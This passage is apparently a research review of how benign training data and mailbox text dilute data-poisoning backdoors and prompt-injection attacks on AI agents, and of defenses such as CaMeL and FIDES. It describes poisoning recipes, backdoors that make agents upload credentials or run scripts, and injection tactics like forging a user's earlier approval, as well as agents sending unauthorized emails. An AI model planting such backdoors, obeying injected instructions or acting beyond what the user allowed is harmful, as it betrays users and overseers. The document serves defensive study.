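The assumption makes large models look safe because developers give larger models more data. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, where parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. The table compares the two views for poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens, the average in this study:

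| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Documents needed to make up 0.1% | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

If an attack needs a fixed share of the training data, making the dataset twenty times larger means the attacker must write and plant twenty times more documents. But if the attack needs a fixed number of documents, the attacker's work stays the same and the required share falls to a twentieth.

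### 250 documents

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. A model with the backdoor would output gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 malicious documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. The attack failed with 100 malicious documents.

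Model size and the amount of training data grew together in this comparison, so two effects may have canceled out. More clean data may weaken the poison a little, while larger models may learn more from each poisoned document. Souly and colleagues allow for this possibility. They also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and double the usual data and got similar results, but those tests covered only a fourfold range of data.

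The fine-tuning experiments are a cleaner test of dilution because the model stayed the same. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests but obey them when a trigger followed. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. A formula fitted to the results implies that an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The researchers also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, and the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes.

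Later data on false beliefs point the same way. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted short texts that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They report their results by share, but they gave every model about 40 tokens per parameter, so the amount of poison is easy to work out. The last column shows how much more often the pretrained model preferred the attacker's company than a clean model did:

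| Model size (parameters) | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Shift in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

When the amount of poisoned data was similar, a tenfold difference in its share of the training data hardly mattered. Here too, the model with more clean data was also the larger one.

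### Why clean text might not dilute a trigger

A plausible reason is that a rare trigger meets no contrary examples. Suppose a model learns what follows a trigger roughly by counting. If g documents show gibberish after it and c documents show normal text, the model expects gibberish with probability

g / (g + c)

If 250 poisoned documents contain a trigger that appears nowhere else, 100% of the documents containing the trigger are poisoned, however many other documents there are. If the trigger were a word that also appeared in a million clean documents, that share would be about 0.025%, and doubling the corpus with more clean text of the same kind would halve it. Similarly, only emails containing the real bank account number contradict a false one.

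If this explanation is right, the fixed number of poisoned documents should be enough for rare triggers but not for common ones. It would count against the explanation if clean documents containing the trigger did nothing to weaken a backdoor, or if documents without the trigger weakened it a lot. The explanation also doesn't account for why 100 poisoned documents weren't enough, since all the documents containing the trigger were poisoned in that case too.

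There is some evidence that adding text to a training set can dilute an item even when none of that text contradicts it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters memorized the inserted text less well when trained on the larger set. The researchers recommend dilution as a protection for private data, which can include items that no other text contradicts, such as a password.

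The two studies may be compatible. Repeating an exact passage is a different task from learning one simple rule that 250 documents share. The smaller Hubble model was also trained on more data relative to its size, up to 500 tokens per parameter, compared with at most about 40 in the gibberish experiment. Dilution might therefore appear when training data grows much faster than model size. This matters in practice because Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' largest training set.

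Clean data can also make a backdoor stronger. In an experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model told to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. After fine-tuning on these lists alone, a second copy of the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction to the training data, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone didn't have this effect.

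Clarke and colleagues attribute this to contrast. In the poisoned data, the name always appears together with the task of continuing a list, so the model can't tell whether the name or the task goes with German. The clean lists show the same task without the name, which leaves the name as the explanation for the German. General instruction data, used in place of the clean lists, had no such effect. Documents without the trigger can therefore matter, contrary to the simple counting account, though in this case they helped the attacker. The same contrast may have helped the attack in the fine-tuning tests on Llama, where Souly and colleagues matched every poisoned example with a refusal of a harmful request that lacked the trigger.

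The effect has limits. With 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor. More clean data weakened the backdoor again when training batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average.

Theory so far supports a weaker claim than that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough however much clean data there is. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) solves a very simple model exactly and calculates how strong a trigger must be when a share π of the data is poisoned. The required strength grows as π^(−1/2) if the model can't learn new features, and as π^(−1/4) if it can. Cutting the poisoned share twentyfold therefore requires a trigger about 4.5 times as strong without feature learning and 2.1 times as strong with it. Dilution is a much weaker defense when the model learns features, but the attacker still needs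 a stronger trigger as the share of clean data grows.

The percentage of poisoned data still matters for a different kind of harm, worse predictions on ordinary text. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that this damage followed a power law in the poisoned share, so adding clean data reduces it. This fits the counting account, because ordinary text contains plenty of examples that contradict the poison.

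### More complex behaviors

Anthropic limited the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", such as writing gibberish. Two studies from 2026 tried to plant actions that would harm a user.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 runs. The backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. It failed even with 750 that made up 49% of the data, and became common only from about 1,000. Its success rate showed no steady trend as the poisoned share of the data rose. These results support the view that a backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned examples rather than a fixed percentage, but the number is far higher than the 50 to 90 that taught GPT-3.5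 Turbo to switch languages. The evidence is also limited because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

As in the experiment with Michael, clean data kept the backdoor hidden, so an attacker who wants to escape notice needs some of it. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with the backdoor misbehaved on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

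In the larger test, reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The attacker wanted the agent to download and run a script. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned and the trigger was a certain kind of file path, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts.

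That share corresponds to about 500,000 short documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, using a rare string as the trigger, which was less effective even at the full amount. In single training runs, the agent issued the command on 20.0% of prompts at the full amount and on 1.4% with 2,500 documents. Those 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. Making a model take a harmful action therefore seems to require much more poisoned data than making it produce gibberish. We can't tell from this experiment whether the number of poisoned documents or their percentage of the training data matters, because the training set always had 100 billion tokens and both fell together.

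With the same clean text and the same poison, success with the file-path trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the next and 92.7% in the largest. This makes it more plausible that larger models offset some of the dilution in the gibberish experiment. Whether the trend continues is unknown, since these models are smaller than the 13 billion parameters that Souly and colleagues reached, and the leading commercial models are probably far larger than that.

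### Clean training after the poison

Clean data protects better when it comes after the poisoned data than when the two are mixed. Souly and colleagues gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that switched its output to German, then continued pretraining on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had arranged the poisoned data. In the Llama experiments, when all the poisoned data came first, clean fine-tuning brought the attack's success close to zero by 100,000 examples.

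Training that opposed the behavior worked much faster. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate to below 30%. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, 2,000 such examples cut it almost to zero. The content of the clean data evidently mattered more than its volume, but a developer who didn't know about the backdoor might not think to include these examples.

Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived two stages of clean training after supervised fine-tuning. Its success rate with the file-path trigger was 92.0% before those stages and 92.7% after them. They trained the agent to be helpful, safe and good with commands, but nothing in them specifically corrected the planted rule. The much larger amount of poisoned data may also explain the difference.

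False beliefs faded more easily. After fine-tuning, Graf and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model kept less than 15% of the shift caused by the largest dose of poison, while their smallest model kept about 40%. Larger models lost more of the poison's effect, the reverse of what happened with the agents. Neither study tested why, but perhaps a preference for Boeing competes with other training data, while a rule about an unusual file path doesn't.

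### Getting the documents in

The training experiments placed the poison directly in the data. A real attacker has to get it past web crawlers and filters, much as a malicious email has to get past a search engine. Graf and colleagues estimated the chances for comments posted on other people's websites. About 3.4% of crawled pages had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the quality filters. The product is

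0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would have to try about 190,000. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. They simulated the comments to avoid harming real sites, so the estimate leaves out some protections against spam. It also relies on one openly published set of filters.

The figure may also be too low for a backdoor. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but kept about two thirds of the false claims.

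Collecting more text doesn't make this step harder for the attacker. A developer who wants a larger training set has to crawl more pages or filter them less strictly, and either can let in more planted comments. Souly and colleagues point out that if the number of documents needed stays roughly constant, a larger dataset gives the attacker more places to put them.

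## The argument for relying on dilution

Suppose a company lets an assistant read its staff's mail and sees almost no successful attacks. It might conclude that the amount of ordinary mail is protection enough. That conclusion follows only if five things are true:

1. Attacks fail at a measured rate because of the benign text around them.
2. The rate holds when an attacker knows about the benign text and changes the attack.
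3. It holds when the company switches to another model.
4. The company, and not the attacker, controls how much benign text there is and where the malicious item sits in it.
5. The share of attacks that still succeed is low enough for the number of attempts.

If only the first is true, the company knows how one set of attacks did against one version of its system.

### Support at each step of the chain

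The number of attempts concerns the whole chain, and control over volume is mixed at every step. The other three conditions depend on how the attack fails:

| How the attack fails | Benign text has a measured effect | Survives an adaptive attacker | Survives a better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search leaves the item out | Yes, for off-topic text | No | Mostly |
| The agent stops before opening it | In one small test | No | Doubtful |
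| The model pays it too little attention | Not shown at ordinary inbox lengths | Little tested | Doubtful |
| The model reads an instruction and ignores it | Rarely | No | Unclear |
| The model reads a false statement and rejects it | Yes, if other items contain the answer | In part | Unclear |

Dilution has its strongest measured effect at the search step, but a ten-token prefix removed nearly all of it. Genuine records probably offer the most durable protection, because an attacker who plants a false account number can't delete the old invoices. Software that takes a vote across the retrieved passages can guarantee the right answer, as long as the attacker controls few enough of them.

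The company chooses the search engine, the number of emails to retrieve and their order in the prompt. The attacker chooses the malicious email's subject and length, how many copies to send and when to send them. If an assistant reads the newest mail first, an attacker can get the malicious email read first by sending it just before the working day starts.

An attacker can also supply some of the surrounding text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had asked only for read-only work, such as a summary, and the attacker tried to make the assistant send an email. Messages that simply claimed the user's permission succeeded in 0.67% of 150 scenarios. When a second copy of the model repeatedly rewrote each message using feedback on earlier failures, the success rate rose to 96.7%.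 The most common tactic was to invent an earlier message in which the user had given permission. Other people's mail doesn't expose such a forgery, so the assistant would have to check what the user really sent.

### Robustness that vanished

Models that seemed robust have failed under better attacks before. In the 2010s many researchers studied adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier name the wrong object. The standard attack computes a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. It changes the image slightly in that direction and repeats.

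Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a leading machine learning conference. Their developers had said they would withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier. Seven of the nine relied on making the gradient useless, for example by adding a step that has no derivative or by altering the image at random. This stopped the standard attack, but image changes that fool the classifier still existed. The researchers found them by replacing the step that had no derivative with a smooth approximation, or by averaging over many random draws. Six of the seven then failed completely and one failed partially.

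Athalye and colleagues note that a developer can break the gradient without meaning to. A search that leaves out a malicious email is a similar accidental defense. The model might still follow the email's instructions if it received them, so the attacker only needs another way to get the email to the model.

One defense in the study, adversarial training, held up fairly well. In this method, developers attack the classifier throughout its training and teach it the right answers. The classifier still got 47% of images right under attack. So the history implies that surviving a weak attack is poor evidence that a defense works, but not that every defense will collapse.

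Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did the same for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They took 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and tuned their attacks to each one. Some attacks used gradients or reinforcement learning. Others used an evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attempts. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. Attack success rates rose above 90% against most of the defenses.

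These included some of the safeguards from the long-text tests. In *MINE*, repeating the user's task after the data was the simple safeguard that held up best as texts grew. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks got past it about 1% of the time, while the evolutionary search did so more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, the success rates were 2% and 96%. The attack that Nasr and colleagues print against the repeated task presents the malicious action as something the user's task requires. Such wording would probably also look less out of place among ordinary work emails.

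None of the study's 12 defenses was dilution, so its results apply to dilution only by analogy. The attackers also had large computing budgets and, in some tests, could see a detector's confidence score. Someone emailing a company can't see that score or the other emails in the inbox, and not knowing what those emails contain could make an attack harder to tune.

But an attacker can practice on another system. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tried the best emails written against Claude Sonnet 4.6, unchanged, on other models. The emails worked almost as well on Gemini 3 Pro (92.6%) and GPT-5.2 (89.3%), and less well on GPT-5.4 (63.3%). An attacker could also refine the attack on a mock inbox built from public emails, although nobody seems to have measured how well the result would work on a real one.

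### A rate measured on one model

Better recall may remove the protection that came from a model overlooking malicious text, while better training may add resistance. Resistance varied between models in a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), where 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In each of 41 scenarios, the attacker controlled part of one email, file or web page. An attack usually counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

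A model's general ability was a weak predictor of how often attacks on it succeeded. The correlation between a model's score on a set of hard science questions and the success rate of attacks was −0.31, which could easily be chance with only 13 models (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on those questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% on Kimi K2. The researchers think a developer's training methods matter more.

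Upgrading to a newer model can make attacks much less likely to succeed. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model, 45% succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The choice of model within one generation matters too. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Sol, which implies that 2.87% of indirect attacks succeed. The rate for GPT-6 Astra was 0.21%. If both rates come from the same test, a company that moved from Astra to Sol would let through nearly 14 times as many attacks.

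These rates don't isolate the effect of benign text. In *MINE*, though, the same added text affected the three models' results differently, so a measurement of dilution on one model doesn't carry over to another.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

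1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the success rate per attempt would have to be no more than about 1 in 10,000.

Real attempts aren't independent, because some targets are easy and others almost immune. This makes repetition less useful than the formula implies. Suppose half of all assistants never fall for a certain attack and the other half fall for it 2% of the time. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen assistant have only a 43% chance of succeeding at least once, and no number of attempts would raise that chance above 50%.

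Published figures show this flattening. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a test by Gray Swan, which also ran the contest. VentureBeat took the figures for Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 report. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

| Model and setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
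|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |

In a restricted coding environment, by contrast, none of 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 succeeded, so a company can't apply a rate measured in one setting to another.

The contest data also suggest that weaknesses cluster. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, or roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had independently had a 0.5% chance of success, about seven scenarios would have gone without a success, but 24 did. This calculation is rough because participants didn't spread their attempts evenly. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Most emails fail against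 a model with clustered weaknesses, however often the attacker sends them, but an email that works once is likely to work again.

However, attackers can learn, which raises their success rate. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test, the attacker had up to 45 tries per scenario. Forty-five independent tries at the starting rate of 0.67% would have succeeded in about 26% of scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in 96.7%. Even the attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases, because its writer had already seen the assistant's instructions. In the contest, the number of successes on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

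The newest models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, in Gray Swan's test, the chance of an attack succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The figure for GPT-6 Astra was 8.5%, though the set of attacks may have been different. In Anthropic's tests of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, that result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.3%.

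A rate near zero may also mean that the test was easy. PromptArmor, which sells protection against such attacks, built its benchmark around long business tasks such as analyzing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes the benchmark as the only known one with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

Test rates aren't forecasts of real breaches, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out. Contest participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the rates leave out harmful actions that the agent's reply revealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate.

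When p is low, halving it roughly doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs. In the invented inbox where search cut the success rate from 60% to 1.2%, an attacker would need 58 independent attempts for an even chance of success, and sending 58 emails takes seconds. Emails on different subjects might work, but copies of one irrelevant email wouldn't, because the search would leave them all out.

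### The best case for dilution

Dilution takes no extra effort, because the benign mail is already there. It also stops careless attacks. For example, the search never returned Chang and colleagues' plain malicious documents. To do better, an attacker has to guess what the user will ask and which embedding model the company uses.

Security researchers disagree about whether this extra cost matters. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense offers no real security if a day's work on ordinary rented computers can break it. Chang and colleagues' attack cost less than a dollar per question. Nasr and colleagues beat every detector they tested, but they say detectors remain useful against unsophisticated attackers. The same reasoning applies to dilution, which gives some protection to a company that receives thousands of crude attacks for every skilled one.

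The best evidence that benign text can improve a model's judgment comes from another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments. They wrote 300 conversations in which a user let an assistant handle one kind of request from a certain sender. The sender then asked for something outside that permission. Without any history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the request in 29.9% of cases. After earlier legitimate requests from the same sender, it did so in 7.0%. GPT-5.4 fell from 36.2% to 24.5% and Gemini 3 Pro from 32.2% to 24.2%. All three still carried out at least 93% of permitted requests, so the history hadn't simply made them less likely to act on requests in general.

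However, that history was closely relevant, and there was no attacker. The model probably couldn't learn from unrelated newsletters what the sender may ask for. The researchers also warn that someone who takes part in the early exchanges could shift the model's idea of what is normal.

Dilution can be useful as one layer of defense among several. Suppose search returns 2% of malicious emails and the model obeys 5% of those it reads. Then 0.1% succeed. But some layers help much more than others. Anthropic tested browser agents against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. Its older safeguards cut the success rate on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones cut it to 1.4%. Layers can also interfere with each other. Long benign text weakened some warnings and guardrails, so multiplying rates from separate tests may underestimate how often attacks succeed.

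A company can reasonably count dilution as a layer of defense if it has measured the drop in attack success with its other safeguards running, and if some of that drop remains when attackers know how the system works. It also has to repeat the measurement whenever the model or the search changes. The company should be able to bear the damage if dilution fails, which rules out using it as the only safeguard against a malicious email triggering a bank transfer.

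### Will agents always be open to injection?

Better measurement won't help if some attacks look exactly like legitimate mail, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue is the real difficulty. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. Nothing is wrong with the text itself, so whether the email is an attack depends on whether the head actually approved the refund.

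The formal argument compares a situation where the approval is real with one where an attacker invented it. The agent sees the same thing in both, so it must act with the same probability q. It therefore carries out the attack with probability q and blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − q. These two error rates always add up to 1, so the agent can reduce one only by increasing the other.

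In support, the researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, with one version claiming an authority the user hadn't given. Two widely used injection detectors told the versions apart about as well as guessing, with AUROC scores of 0.43 and 0.59. A model trained to resist injections did worse than the model it was built on. When the user asked only for a summary and the message claimed authority, the trained model wrongly sent an email in 88.2% of cases, compared with 54.0% for the original.

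The title of their paper makes a stronger claim than the proof supports. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't establish that two such situations will always exist, because that depends on what the agent can verify. The agent can confirm the sender with a cryptographic signature, confirm the approval in a company record, or ask the user. Each check removes some of the ambiguity, though Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect attackers to find contexts that no check covers.

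The results for Opus 5 support a more hopeful view, and The Decoder's headline suggests that browser-based injection may be a solved problem. But the same article cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. These positions are compatible because a model can learn to reject nearly every attack in a test and still have no way to verify whether a plausible approval is true.

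Other mail can sometimes expose a forgery. If a forged thread quotes the user, for example, the sent folder won't contain the quoted message. But the assistant has to look for it, and a deliberate check like that is a designed defense rather than an effect of dilution.

### How to test for dilution

A company that wants to know what its benign mail contributes could proceed like this:

1. Put the malicious item where the model is most likely to read it, such as in the report that the user wants summarized. Check that all the text fits in the context window.
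2. Run the attack with no benign items and no safeguards. If it rarely works even then, use a stronger attack, because a weak one can't show what volume adds. Athalye and colleagues recommend a similar check for images: an attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed.
3. Keep the attack fixed and add benign items in several steps, say 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 emails. Use different sets of emails, some on the same subject as the attack, and vary the position separately.
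4. Log whether the model read the item, and report non-encounter, resistance and success as separate figures. Anthropic already does part of this in its browser tests, where it counts only the attacks that each model encountered.
5. Let adaptive attackers try, with full knowledge of the system, and give the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Include people as well as software. On a selected set of cases, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants between them beat every one.
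6. Score the agent's actions directly where possible, for instance by checking which emails it sent. Nasr and colleagues found that models used as judges can themselves be fooled.
7. Repeat the test after each change to the model, the search or the safeguards.

Sample size limits what any such test can establish. If no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing that fewer than one attack in 10,000 succeeds would take about 30,000 trials with no successes. Few companies will run that many, so most can rule out only much higher rates.

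New attackers are becoming easier to find. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated its contest several times in 2026 and is offering large prizes in a three-week challenge to attack agent software in commercial use.

### Designs that allow for a fooled model

A designer can limit what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text, instead of relying on the model to overlook or reject an attack. CaMeL, a 2025 system, does this by dividing the work. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. A program then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

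If a worker asks for a summary of 200 emails, the plan is to read them, summarize them and show the result. The malicious email about the sales forecast may well mislead the second model, and the summary may suffer. But the plan has no step that sends mail, and the second model can't add one, however many benign emails surround the malicious one.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly all injection attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as "comparatively modest" and reports that CaMeL was much more secure than spotlighting or repeating the user's task. The loss will be larger for tasks that depend on what an email asks for. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's main objection to strict isolation is that an agent that never lets outside text affect its actions can't act on a genuine approval.

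*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system meant to reduce this drawback. FIDES labels data by how confidential it is and how far the agent can trust it. Fixed rules then determine which actions the agent may take. A rule might allow the agent to answer a customer's question after reading an outside email, but not to attach a confidential forecast. FIDES can also hide selected text from the planning model so that it doesn't influence later decisions. On AgentDojo, this let an agent complete a wider range of tasks securely.

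A simpler limit is to require the user's approval before any message leaves the company. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested a version of this rule as a written instruction, in 100 email threads that mixed a permitted internal task with an unapproved message to an outsider. Without the instruction, GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. With it, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never sent the message, and GPT-5.2 sent it in 12% of threads. All three still completed the internal task at a high rate. GPT-5.2's remaining failures are a reason to enforce such a rule in software, where it doesn't depend on the model following it.

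These limits must also cover messages between agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes a team of agents that all use CaMeL. The agents that receive the planted text from a tool treat it as untrusted, but one of them can pass it on to the email agent, whose planning model treats it as an ordinary request. The email agent then sends private information to the attacker.
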